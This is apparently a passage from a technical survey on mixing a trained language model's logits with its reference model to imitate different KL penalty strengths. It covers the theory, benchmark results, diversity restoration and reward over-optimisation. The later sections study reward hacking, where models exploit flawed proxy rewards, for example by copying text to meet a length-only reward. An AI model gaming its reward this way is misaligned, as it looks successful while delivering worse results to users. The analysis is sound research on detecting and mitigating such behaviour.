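Tan and colleagues use a beam search that scores chunks of tokens, which reduces their error bound by a factor of about the chunk length. They multiply a model's probabilities by a power of the ratio between its probabilities under a prompt announcing excellent reasoning and one announcing wrong reasoning, rather than mixing a reference model with a trained one. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 64.0% correctly with the better of two mixing weights, compared with 57.0% for ordinary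 beam search and 32.6% for plain sampling. Their main comparison has no token-by-token version of the same mixture, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from looking further ahead. The formulas for reward and drift also don't describe the output of beam search, because it looks for high-scoring responses instead of sampling from the mixture.

### When training has not reached the optimum

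Any trained model that gives some probability to everything the reference can write is the optimum for its own implicit reward, β log(π₁/π₀), however it was trained and whenever training stopped. With a perfect sampler, the mixture is therefore always the best trade between implicit reward and drift. How well it trades the intended reward against drift depends on how closely the implicit reward tracks the reward that training was supposed to maximise.

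At the optimum, expected reward rises at a rate of Var(r)/β per unit of λ. For any trained model, the rate is

change in expected reward = Cov( r, log(π₁/π₀) )

with the covariance taken under the mixture at that λ. Mixing in more of the trained model raises the real reward only while this covariance is positive. Near the reference, the gain at a given drift is about

ρ × √( 2 × Var(r) × drift )

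where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the log-ratio under the reference. An implicit reward with a correlation of 0.5 therefore earns half of what the best policy could earn for the same small drift.

Early stopping shows how a gap can arise. If every update multiplied each response's probability by the exponential of its reward, training would move along the path of best policies, and stopping early would be equivalent to using a larger β. Ordinary gradient ascent instead changes a response's logit in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. The earlier example had three responses with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. A small gradient step on their logits gives log-ratios, relative to the first response, in the proportions 0, 0.40 and 0.44. The best response gains only slightly more than the second best because the reference rarely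 produces it.

The correlation with the true reward is still 0.94, so mixing near the reference loses little. But if we extrapolate from this early model until it has drifted 1.21 nats, its reward is 1.47, compared with 1.62 for the best policy. A real network also shares parameters between responses, which can push the log-ratio in directions unrelated to the reward.

DPO learns the implicit reward directly from human comparisons, but its loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair. If the log-ratios of both responses fall by the same amount, the loss does not change, and the lost probability must go to other responses. Their implicit rewards then rise even though no human judged them better. A low loss on the training pairs therefore doesn't show that the implicit reward is accurate for the responses the mixture will generate.

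*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) extends logit mixing to models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, on the assumption that this training also optimises an implicit reward. As explained above, such a reward always exists, but it may not correspond to anything useful. Each model has to be tested for this, for instance by scoring several responses to the same prompt and comparing the scores with the log-ratios.

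Tan and colleagues' results suggest how much this can vary between tasks, although their log-ratio comes from two prompts instead of from training. Raising its weight from 0.25 to 0.7 improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 61.0% to 64.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the log-ratio helped at the lower weight, but the same increase cut the score from 31.3% to 23.5%, slightly below beam search without the log-ratio. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct also did worse on GPQA at the higher weight, while two smaller models did slightly better.

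### Training without a KL penalty

In the recent recipes that omit the KL penalty, β is 0. β/λ is then 0 for every λ, so no mixing weight corresponds to retraining at another strength. The models can still be mixed, and the mixture remains optimal when the trained model's log-ratio is treated as the reward. If the log-ratio increases linearly with the actual reward, the inverse of the slope serves as an effective β, which depends on the learning rate and on when training stopped.

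The objective doesn't keep the log-ratio close to that line. Suppose a question has two correct answers, the reference gives them equal probability, and an automatic checker gives both a reward of 1. The best policy at any positive β keeps them equally likely, but a model trained without a penalty can give one answer 99 times the probability of the other without losing any reward. Mixing this model with the reference at λ = 0.5 only reduces the ratio to about 10 to 1, and extrapolating to λ = 2 increases it to about 9,800 to 1.

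If training without a penalty does reach its optimum, the situation is worse, because the trained model then shows only which response is best. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses and two rewards. The first reward is 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, and the second reward reverses these scores. The third response scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Training on either reward alone puts all the probability on the response with the highest score. The third response has the highest average reward, but both trained models give it zero probability, as they do the fourth, so no method that uses only the trained models can tell the two apart.

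### Which penalties preserve the reward

The same loss of information can occur with a penalty. Shi and colleagues consider penalties of the form

β × Σ_y π₀(y) f( π(y)/π₀(y) )

where f is a convex function. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL penalty. Its slope, log x + 1, falls without limit as x approaches zero, so the best policy never reduces to zero the probability of a response that the reference can produce. Every reward then leaves a distinct trace in the trained model's probabilities. Shi and colleagues call a function with no finite slope at zero a barrier function. The KL divergence in either direction, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences that they consider all qualify.

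Total variation and the chi-squared divergence do not have a barrier function. For chi-squared, f(x) = (x − 1)² and its slope at zero is −2, so a sufficiently bad response gets a probability of exactly zero. Among responses with zero probability, one with a reward of −10 can't be distinguished from one with −1,000. Shi and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that without a barrier function, every method of combining the models fails for some rewards. For any such method and any number C, there are rewards for which it scores at least C below another available policy, with or without the penalty counted. This is a worst-case result for at least two rewards and four responses, and the rewards are constructed for the proof, so it does not mean that mixing such models usually fails.

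Adding logits can also be the wrong way to combine models even with a barrier function. If training penalised KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀), the optimum would be close to a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities, not the geometric mixture.

### How far imperfect training can throw the mixture off

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 4 bounds the effect of imperfect training under the usual KL penalty. Suppose that the log-probability of every response under each trained model is within L of its value under the exact optimum for that model's reward. Suppose also that the KL divergence from the reference to each trained model, and to each exact optimum, is at most C. Then

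KL( mixture ‖ exact optimum ) ≤ 2 × exp(C) × L

Multiplying the left side by the KL strength gives the mixture's shortfall on the penalised objective. The condition on C uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the drift in RLHF, so this divergence is large when the trained model almost never gives responses that the reference often gives. The bound is 5.4L at C = 1 and nearly 300L at C = 5. Taken literally, the bound suggests that mixing becomes unreliable very quickly as models move away from the reference.

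The exponential factor is unnecessary, however. If each trained model's log-probabilities are off by at most L, so is any weighted average of them. The normalising constant can add at most another L, so the mixture's log-probabilities are within 2L of the optimum's. The KL divergence is an average of these differences, so it is also at most 2L. When one of the models is the reference, which has no error, the bound becomes 2λL and also holds for extrapolation, where λ is above 1. This bound grows in proportion to λ and doesn't depend separately on distance from the reference.

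Even the tighter bound is hard to use, because L is the largest error on any possible response, including ones that nobody will ever sample. Errors on individual tokens also add up, so an error of 0.05 nats in the same direction at each of 100 tokens makes L at least 5. Both bounds describe mixtures of whole responses and leave out the token-level error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that their analysis ignores the errors a neural network makes when it approximates a policy.

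### Vocabularies and access to logits

Logit mixing requires models to share a vocabulary. A reference model and the model trained from it normally do, unless someone has added tokens to the trained model. For models with different tokenisers, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* converts each model into a distribution over bytes by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text. There are too many sequences to list, so a search over the most promising ones approximates the sum.

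The program also needs each model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, so an interface that returns only finished text won't work. Probabilities for the few most likely tokens aren't enough either, because a token missing from one model's list may rank high on the other's, and the program then can't compute that token's mixed logit. In practice, exact logit mixing is limited to models whose weights are available, unless the companies that run the models do the mixing themselves.

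## What happens when a trained model is mixed back towards its reference?

If the theory holds well enough in practice, a mixture should behave like a model trained at the corresponding KL strength. Liu and colleagues tested this by training those models and comparing them with the mixtures. In their first test, the reward depended only on a summary's length, and the mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards across the weights tested. Their main test used a reward learned from human comparisons.

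### Summaries of Reddit posts

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, an older Google language model, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a second T5-Large on human comparisons of summaries as the reward model, then optimised the first for that reward at a KL strength of β = 0.1. Mixing this optimised model with its SFT reference at weights of 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10 imitates KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained a separate model at each of these strengths. Every model summarised 1,000 test posts, and PaLM 2, a larger Google model, picked the better summary in each pair. They shuffled the order of each pair because such a judge may favour whichever summary comes first.

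The win rates of the mixtures closely followed those of the retrained models, even at weights (λ) above 1. Some mixtures with λ above 1 beat the model trained at β = 0.1, and retraining with a weaker penalty confirmed the improvement. The original model was over-regularised, meaning its penalty had held it too close to the reference. When Liu and colleagues trained with DPO at the same β, mixtures with λ below 1 did better, which suggested that the penalty should be stronger. A good β for one training method can therefore be a poor one for another on the same task, so it is useful to be able to search for β with little compute.

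Two models can have equal win rates but different distributions, since different summaries can please a judge equally. Pairwise accuracy is a stricter test. It measures how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred in an existing pair. Mixtures and retrained models agree on this measure at small λ, but the gap widens as λ grows. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, where token-level mixing approximates the retrained model less well.

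This can happen because token-level mixing divides by a normalising constant Z at each step. The product of these constants differs from one summary to another, so it can change which of two summaries scores higher. Suppose that at some step the reference gives two tokens 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then log Z is only −0.005 at λ = 0.5, but it is 0.04 at λ = 2, 0.34 at λ = 5 and 1.15 at λ = 10. Any error that training left in the log-ratio also grows in proportion to λ. The win rates don't show the problem, perhaps because PaLM 2 judged only text that the models had written, whereas pairwise accuracy also depends on their probabilities for text they might rarely write.

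### Chat quality and arithmetic

Zephyr-7B is an open chat model built from Mistral-7B by SFT and then DPO at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues mixed its SFT and DPO versions at eleven weights λ from 0 to 2 and tested the mixtures on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in multi-turn conversations whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The score was about at its peak at λ = 1, so changing the strength of the KL penalty could do little to improve chat. But the score was still close to its peak at λ = 0.5, and a stronger penalty might preserve abilities that DPO had damaged, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, and did much better at arithmetic.

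| Benchmark | SFT reference | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO retrained, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.47 | 12.74 | 30.02 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.58 | 57.45 | 54.72 |
| ARC | 57.42 | 62.03 | 61.77 |
| HellaSwag | 82.23 | 84.36 | 84.04 |
| MMLU | 61.42 | 61.07 | 61.79 |
| Winogrande | 77.58 | 77.74 | 76.95 |
| Average | 59.78 | 59.23 | 61.55 |

The retrained model recovered nearly three-quarters of the accuracy lost to DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It also kept four-fifths of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The higher average comes entirely from GSM8K, as the other five benchmarks together lowered it by about 0.6 points.

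These scores are for a retrained model, and mixtures were used only to help choose it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, report GSM8K scores for mixtures themselves. They copy a model's bottom layer, place the copy in front of the original layers and train only the copy. They then run text through the network with and without the copy and mix the two sets of logits. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) describes much the same design. Both paths use the same weights for the original layers, but storing intermediate results for earlier tokens takes twice as much memory.

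Zhu and colleagues trained the copied layer with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by AI. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.2% at λ = 0 to 77.8% at λ = 0.5 and 72.7% at λ = 1. Half the weight caused roughly half the loss, and it produced slightly less than half of the small gain on TruthfulQA. With Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.0% at λ = 0 to 60.7% at λ = 1, so there was no loss to recover. Zephyr's favourable trade-off at half the weight therefore cannot be expected of every model.

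### Going past the trained model

Liu and colleagues also tried a task in which PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into ordinary prose without adding any. They trained a reward model to detect invented content and then ran RLHF at β = 0.1. The reward model was accurate on held-out examples, but the RLHF stage had only 91 examples, split into 60 for training, 20 for validation and 11 for evaluation.

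One experiment varied λ from 0.011 to 10. In the published example, the model works from a list of two arguments about letting people discharge student loans in bankruptcy. At λ = 0.011, the response adds a claim about low-income borrowers that was not on the list. At λ = 2, it keeps to the two arguments and still reads as prose. At λ = 5, it copies the arguments word for word and inserts stray numbers and fragments of text. Copying adds no invented claims, so the reward does not discourage it. Because the published result is a single qualitative example, we can't tell from it how often either kind of failure occurs at a given λ.

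Zhu and colleagues tested extrapolation on dialogue. They trained four models with DPO, trying several learning rates and values of β and keeping the best, then mixed each fully trained model with its SFT reference at λ = 2. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the answers. The table shows win rates in percent, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 |
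|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |

Extrapolation clearly helped the two larger models. The results for the smaller models are mixed and less reliable. The smaller models' AlpacaEval scores at λ = 2 are identical, both with and without the length adjustment, which looks like a copying error.

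Zhu and colleagues' training runs with other settings let us compare mixing with retraining. The Qwen2.5-7B scores in the table match those of a run at β = 0.01, so λ = 2 should correspond to retraining at β = 0.005. A run at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate scored 26.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.7% on Arena-Hard, far below the mixture, so mixing approximated retraining poorly in this case. This is probably because neither run reached its optimum. Both lasted one epoch at a low learning rate, and lowering β has little effect if training stops before the penalty becomes the main restraint. Doubling λ, by contrast, doubles the log-ratio regardless of what limited it.

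*DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same method to image-generating diffusion models, where extrapolation can fail. Each generation step samples from an approximately normal distribution, and mixing two models adds their inverse variances, weighted by 1 − λ for the reference and λ for the trained model. If the trained model has twice the variance of the reference, this sum reaches zero at λ = 2, and the mixture is no longer a valid distribution. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so softmax always returns valid probabilities, even when λ is so large that the text is nonsense.

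### Changing the weight as the text goes on

A single λ can suit one part of a conversation better than another. With the copied-layer version of Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that raising λ from 1 to 2 improved the MT-Bench score for the first answer from 8.21 to 8.51 but lowered the score for the follow-up from 6.70 to 5.58. In one conversation, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when the user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first, it listed colours by their popularity over the years. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker follow-ups to preference data that contained only single questions and answers. Keeping λ at 2 for the first answer but lowering it to 0.3 for the follow-up raised the follow-up score to 7.71. Extrapolation alone does not explain the drop, because the mixture of the fully trained DPO model and its reference scored 8.28 on follow-ups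 at λ = 2.

The weight can also change within a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, compared a Llama-3-8B model trained with several rounds of DPO to its SFT version on 1,000 instructions. The two models differed most in the first tokens of a response and much less later. They then tested two ways of switching between the models. One takes the first t tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the SFT model. The other measures the KL divergence between the models at every token and uses the DPO model only where the divergence exceeds a threshold.

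Qi and colleagues used a fixed-weight mixture as their baseline, computed as the softmax of log π₀ + a log(π₁/π₀). This is the geometric mixture with λ = a, which is ordinary logit mixing. Both switching methods did better than the baseline when they plotted reward against drift, using a separate reward model for the scores. They show the advantage in a graph but don't give its size.

This does not contradict the proof that no policy beats the geometric path, because that proof concerns exact mixtures of whole responses and the reward that the trained model is optimal for. Qi and colleagues mixed token by token and scored the responses with a different model. If the log-ratio on later tokens has little to do with that model's scores, a fixed λ adds drift on those tokens without raising the scores much, and switching back to the reference avoids that drift. Qi and colleagues warn that alignment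 concentrated in the opening tokens may improve benchmark scores while leaving models further from what people value.

### Restoring diversity

People may also want to mix a model back towards its reference because training has made its responses too similar. A chat model asked many times for a holiday destination tends to name the same one. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), measures this loss of variety by comparing ten responses to each prompt from a set of user conversations. Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model without instruction training, gave 8.1 distinct kinds of response on average, with a reward of 1.28. The Instruct version gave 2.6 kinds, with a reward of 7.62.

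The amount of diversity that mixing can restore depends on which model is mixed with the trained one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that, on average over 15 tasks, SFT alone removed 38% of the base model's diversity in one line of instruction-following models and 62% in a line trained for long reasoning. Mixing with the SFT model can't be relied on to restore the diversity that SFT removed. The pretrained model is a better source of diversity, but it isn't the reference that RLHF used to measure drift, so λ no longer corresponds to a KL strength.

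Using the same weight for every token also causes a problem. Suppose the pretrained model gives ten destinations 10% each, while the trained model gives one of them 95% and divides the rest equally. At λ = 0.5, that destination still has 59%. Lowering λ to 0.25 reduces this to 29%, but it also gives the pretrained model three-quarters of the weight on everything it handles badly, including punctuation and layout.

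Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, avoids this by choosing one of the two models for each word. The best version uses the trained model for punctuation and formatting, and elsewhere uses the pretrained model where that model's prediction is uncertain. The first token always comes from the trained model. A response can end only when stopping is the trained model's most likely next step, because switching between the models may otherwise end it too early.

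Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings, plotted diversity against quality, and measured the area under the curve, averaged over 22 pairs of measures. BACo reached 0.403, compared with 0.186 for the trained model at different temperatures and 0.261 for the next-best method. On NoveltyBench, which tests how varied a model's responses are, four expert annotators judged BACo's sets of responses more diverse than the trained model's in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83.

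In this study, Wang and colleagues use logit mixing only as a baseline. It was one of two ensemble methods, the better of which supplied 1.5% of the best trade-offs found by any method, while BACo supplied 32.7%. But they give no area for the ensembles, which suggests that they did not sweep the mixing weight. We can therefore learn little from the study about how well logit mixing could do with a well-chosen λ.

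One version of BACo is more informative. It chooses between the models at random, which is close to an arithmetic mixture. On NoveltyBench it reached an area of 0.451, nearly as high as the best version's 0.474. Wang and colleagues argue that random switching mostly varies the wording and adds little variety of meaning. But on measures of meaning alone, random switching still reached 0.409, compared with 0.452 for the best version, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining the two models, whatever the rule for switching between them.

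BACo and logit mixing have almost the same speed and memory use. On one GPU, logit mixing produced 20 tokens a second and used 30 GiB of memory, compared with 40 tokens a second and 15 GiB for the trained model alone. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores diversity by putting the pretrained weights back into selected layers, so only one model has to run.

### Average scores and single answers

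Liu and colleagues present λ as a smooth control over alignment, and their average scores on summaries and chat support this. Zhu and colleagues claim the same for the length of a model's reasoning, but their results are less smooth. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, and trained the copied layer on short solutions. They used SFT rather than RLHF, but the mixing works in the same way. The model reasons slowly at λ = 0 and answers quickly at λ = 1. The table gives averages over eight attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, a competition test, and MATH-500, a broader set.

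| λ | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 55.0% | 11,224 | 89.0% | 3,925 |
| 0 | 51.7% | 10,576 | 87.8% | 3,667 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 9,942 | 88.0% | 3,073 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 8,718 | 86.4% | 2,291 |
| 0.75 | 11.3% | 712 | 70.9% | 480 |
| 1 | 11.3% | 619 | 70.4% | 440 |

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the average response on AIME shrinks by more than 90% and accuracy falls by almost three-quarters. Outside this range, the changes are gradual. The improvement at λ = −0.25, which extrapolates away from quick answers, is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.3 points could easily be chance, though accuracy also rose by 7.5 points on AIME 2025.

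A jump like this can occur even though every probability changes smoothly with λ. Suppose the first token decides whether a response refuses a harmful request, and the reference model refuses 5% of the time and the trained model 99%. The log-odds of refusing rise linearly with λ, which gives refusal rates of 26% at λ = 0.25, 70% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.75. These averages change smoothly even though each response either refuses or complies. The switch happens over a narrower range of λ when the two models disagree more strongly about the deciding token. If their log-odds differ by 20, the rate climbs from 10% to 90% within a range of 0.22. In the 7B model, the token that opens a stretch of reasoning may be the deciding one, which would explain the jump, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

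A single answer can also change gradually with the mixing weight, because mixing affects every later token too. Zhu and colleagues show responses to one mathematics problem at five weights. At λ = 1, the model skips the reasoning stage and gives a wrong answer in 429 tokens. At 0.6, it reasons briefly and answers correctly in 720 tokens. The responses at 0.5, 0 and −0.5 are also correct and take 1,693, 2,192 and 3,380 tokens. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with a crime. The reference model complies and the trained model refuses. At λ = 1/6, the response condemns the crime and then offers general information about it, and at λ = 10, it refuses in garbled text.

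These isolated examples, with one response at each weight, show that intermediate answers are possible. Showing that single answers change smoothly would require many responses to the same prompt at closely spaced weights. Without random sampling, small changes in λ often have no effect. If the mixed model always produces the most likely token, its answer stays the same until λ reaches a value at which a different token becomes the most likely, and everything after that token may then change. In the refusal example, the model would comply at every weight below 0.39 and refuse at every weight above it.

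## Can mixing undo over-optimisation of a flawed reward?

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward while the responses get worse. Mixing the trained model back towards its reference can recover quality lost by training too far, but it can't correct the reward model's mistakes.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge quality at every stage of training would cost too much. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

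The proxy reward kept rising with drift, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold reward closely followed

d × (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

d × (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

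Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not increase gold reward at the same drift, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds generally, a mixture should be no better than a checkpoint saved at the same drift. Mixing would still be useful when only the final model is available.

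Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits GPT-4's judgements of models trained with methods such as DPO. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A safe amount of drift depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the quality of responses is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a drift of K nats, no policy can improve on the reference by more than

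σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root law derived earlier for small drifts. Once K exceeds about log(pM), more drift brings no further guaranteed benefit, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The relation fitted the results well, with R² between 97% and 99%, both for best-of-n sampling and for tilting, which reweights responses by the exponential of the proxy reward and so follows the same path as exact mixing. The formula gives an upper bound on the possible gain, but it doesn't predict how quickly quality falls if a policy drifts too far.

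### When a smaller weight improves quality

Let q(y) be the true quality of a response and r(y) its proxy reward. Along the exact path, the log-probability of a response is log π₀(y) + λr(y)/β, minus a constant that is the same for every response. When λ increases, this log-probability changes at a rate of (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average proxy reward under the current mixture. Multiplying by the response's probability and quality, then summing over all responses, gives

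change in true quality per unit of λ = Cov(q, r) / β

with the covariance taken under the mixture. As with imperfect training, raising λ helps only while the covariance is positive, so quality peaks where it falls to zero.

In the earlier example, the three responses have reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with β = 0.5. If their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0.2, the proxy gives its highest reward to a poor response.

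| λ | Drift (nats) | Proxy reward | True quality | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.152 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 0.068 |
| 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 0.34 | −0.067 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 0.23 | −0.026 |

At first, raising λ mostly moves probability away from the worthless first response, so quality improves. Quality peaks at λ = 0.69, where the gain from replacing the first response with the third equals the loss from making the second, which is the best, less likely. Above λ = 2.17, the mixture is worse than the reference.

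Mixing the trained model back to λ = 0.69 raises quality from 0.34 to 0.36 and nearly halves the drift. But training on the true quality could have reached as high as 0.74 with the same drift of 0.65 nats. Most of the loss in this example comes from the wrong reward, and no choice of λ recovers it.

Some errors in a reward do not cause over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus an error that is independent of quality under the reference. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the two remain independent along the whole path. The covariance of quality with the proxy reward is then the variance of quality, which is never negative, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for normally distributed quality and noise, and infer that such noise alone cannot explain their falling curves. Quality falls only if, among the responses the mixture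 produces, the error raises the reward of worse responses sufficiently more than that of better ones.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives the same covariance condition for soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and chooses one with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled proxy score. It also states that true quality has at most one turning point along paths of this kind, including the exact mixing path. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the proxy reward is uniformly distributed, and quality is 1 for responses between its 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. As λ increases, average quality rises from 0.40 to 0.55, falls to about 0.06, then climbs towards 1. Testing a wide range of weights is therefore safer than stopping at the first peak.

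### A reward for length alone

Liu and colleagues tested mixing with a deliberately poor measure of quality as the reward. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small version of the model in their main experiment, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. They then trained it with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO at β = 0.1. A summary received a reward of 0 if it was 40 to 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise. A model could get the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length.

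The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar length. As λ rose, both earned more reward, but their win rates against the SFT model, as judged by PaLM 2, fell. Mixing therefore reproduced the harm of a weaker penalty as well as its gain in reward.

In a task like this, average quality can't peak at an intermediate mix, at least for a single article. Because there are only two possible rewards, exact mixing changes the share of summaries with the right length but leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. Average quality therefore moves steadily from that of the reference model's typical summaries towards that of its summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. If quality falls, either those summaries were already worse or training did not reach the best policy, perhaps because the model learned to copy. We can't tell which from the experiment.

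The same argument applies to automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. For one prompt, exact mixing can only steadily raise quality, steadily lower it or leave it unchanged as the mixing weight increases. The average over many prompts can still peak at an intermediate weight, because quality rises on some prompts at small weights and falls on others mainly at larger ones.

### Choosing the mixing weight

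Since the proxy reward rises along the whole path, we can't use it to find where quality peaks. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the KL strength with automated evaluators or human judgements. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses responses with both proxy and true scores to estimate the best strength for best-of-n methods. The true scores might come from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every response.

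Even when a better measure of quality provides too little data to train a reward model, it may provide enough to choose λ, because choosing one number requires far less data. A few hundred careful judgements may be enough to compare several values of λ, while Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. The judgements can also be used before any mixing to predict whether to raise or lower λ. If the better of several responses to a prompt tend to have lower log-ratios between the trained model and the reference, the covariance at λ = 1 is negative and a smaller λ should help.

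*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested such tuning with a gold reward model and small proxies, using best-of-n methods instead of logit mixing. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A well-chosen strength for soft best-of-n sampling gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring response, once n reached about 50. In another experiment, the proxies were trained on comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning recovered the peak true reward where over-optimisation occurred, but the reference model was the best choice where a proxy always conflicted with true quality.

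Human judgements can also mislead. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a finding by Wen and colleagues that RLHF can make models more persuasive, so that evaluators accept wrong answers more often. People who chose λ by such judgements might pick a weight that makes answers more convincing but less accurate. Checking answers against known facts would reduce this risk.

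Some faults remain at every weight between 0 and 1. If a bad response is three times as likely as a good one under the reference model and twice as likely under the trained model, it is between two and three times as likely under every mixture of the two. Extrapolation could reverse this order, because training moved the odds in the right direction. In this case, the good response becomes more likely than the bad one when λ exceeds about 2.71. But a weight that large would also magnify every error that training introduced. If training had left the odds at 3 to 1, no value of λ would change them.

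### Extreme rewards at almost no drift

Low drift doesn't guarantee that a model is safe from reward errors. Rewards are heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such rewards, for any target reward, there is a policy that exceeds it on average with as little drift as we like.

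For example, suppose a response from the reference has a probability of 1/t³ of scoring above t on the proxy reward, for every t above 1. Consider a policy whose responses score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and which otherwise behaves almost like the reference. Its average reward is about 15 higher, but its drift is only 0.15 nats. If its responses instead score above one million in one case out of 100,000, the gain is the same and the drift falls to 0.0003 nats. If these extreme scores are errors, the higher reward brings no improvement in quality.

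Kwa and colleagues also give reasons to think this failure is avoidable. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. A bounded reward, such as the output of an automatic checker that returns only 0 or 1, also prevents the problem. Even with heavy tails, the dangerous low-drift policies are only some of the high-reward policies, and Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and drift.

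They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. An automated search for high-scoring inputs found nothing that a policy could exploit with little drift. Using the best input in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

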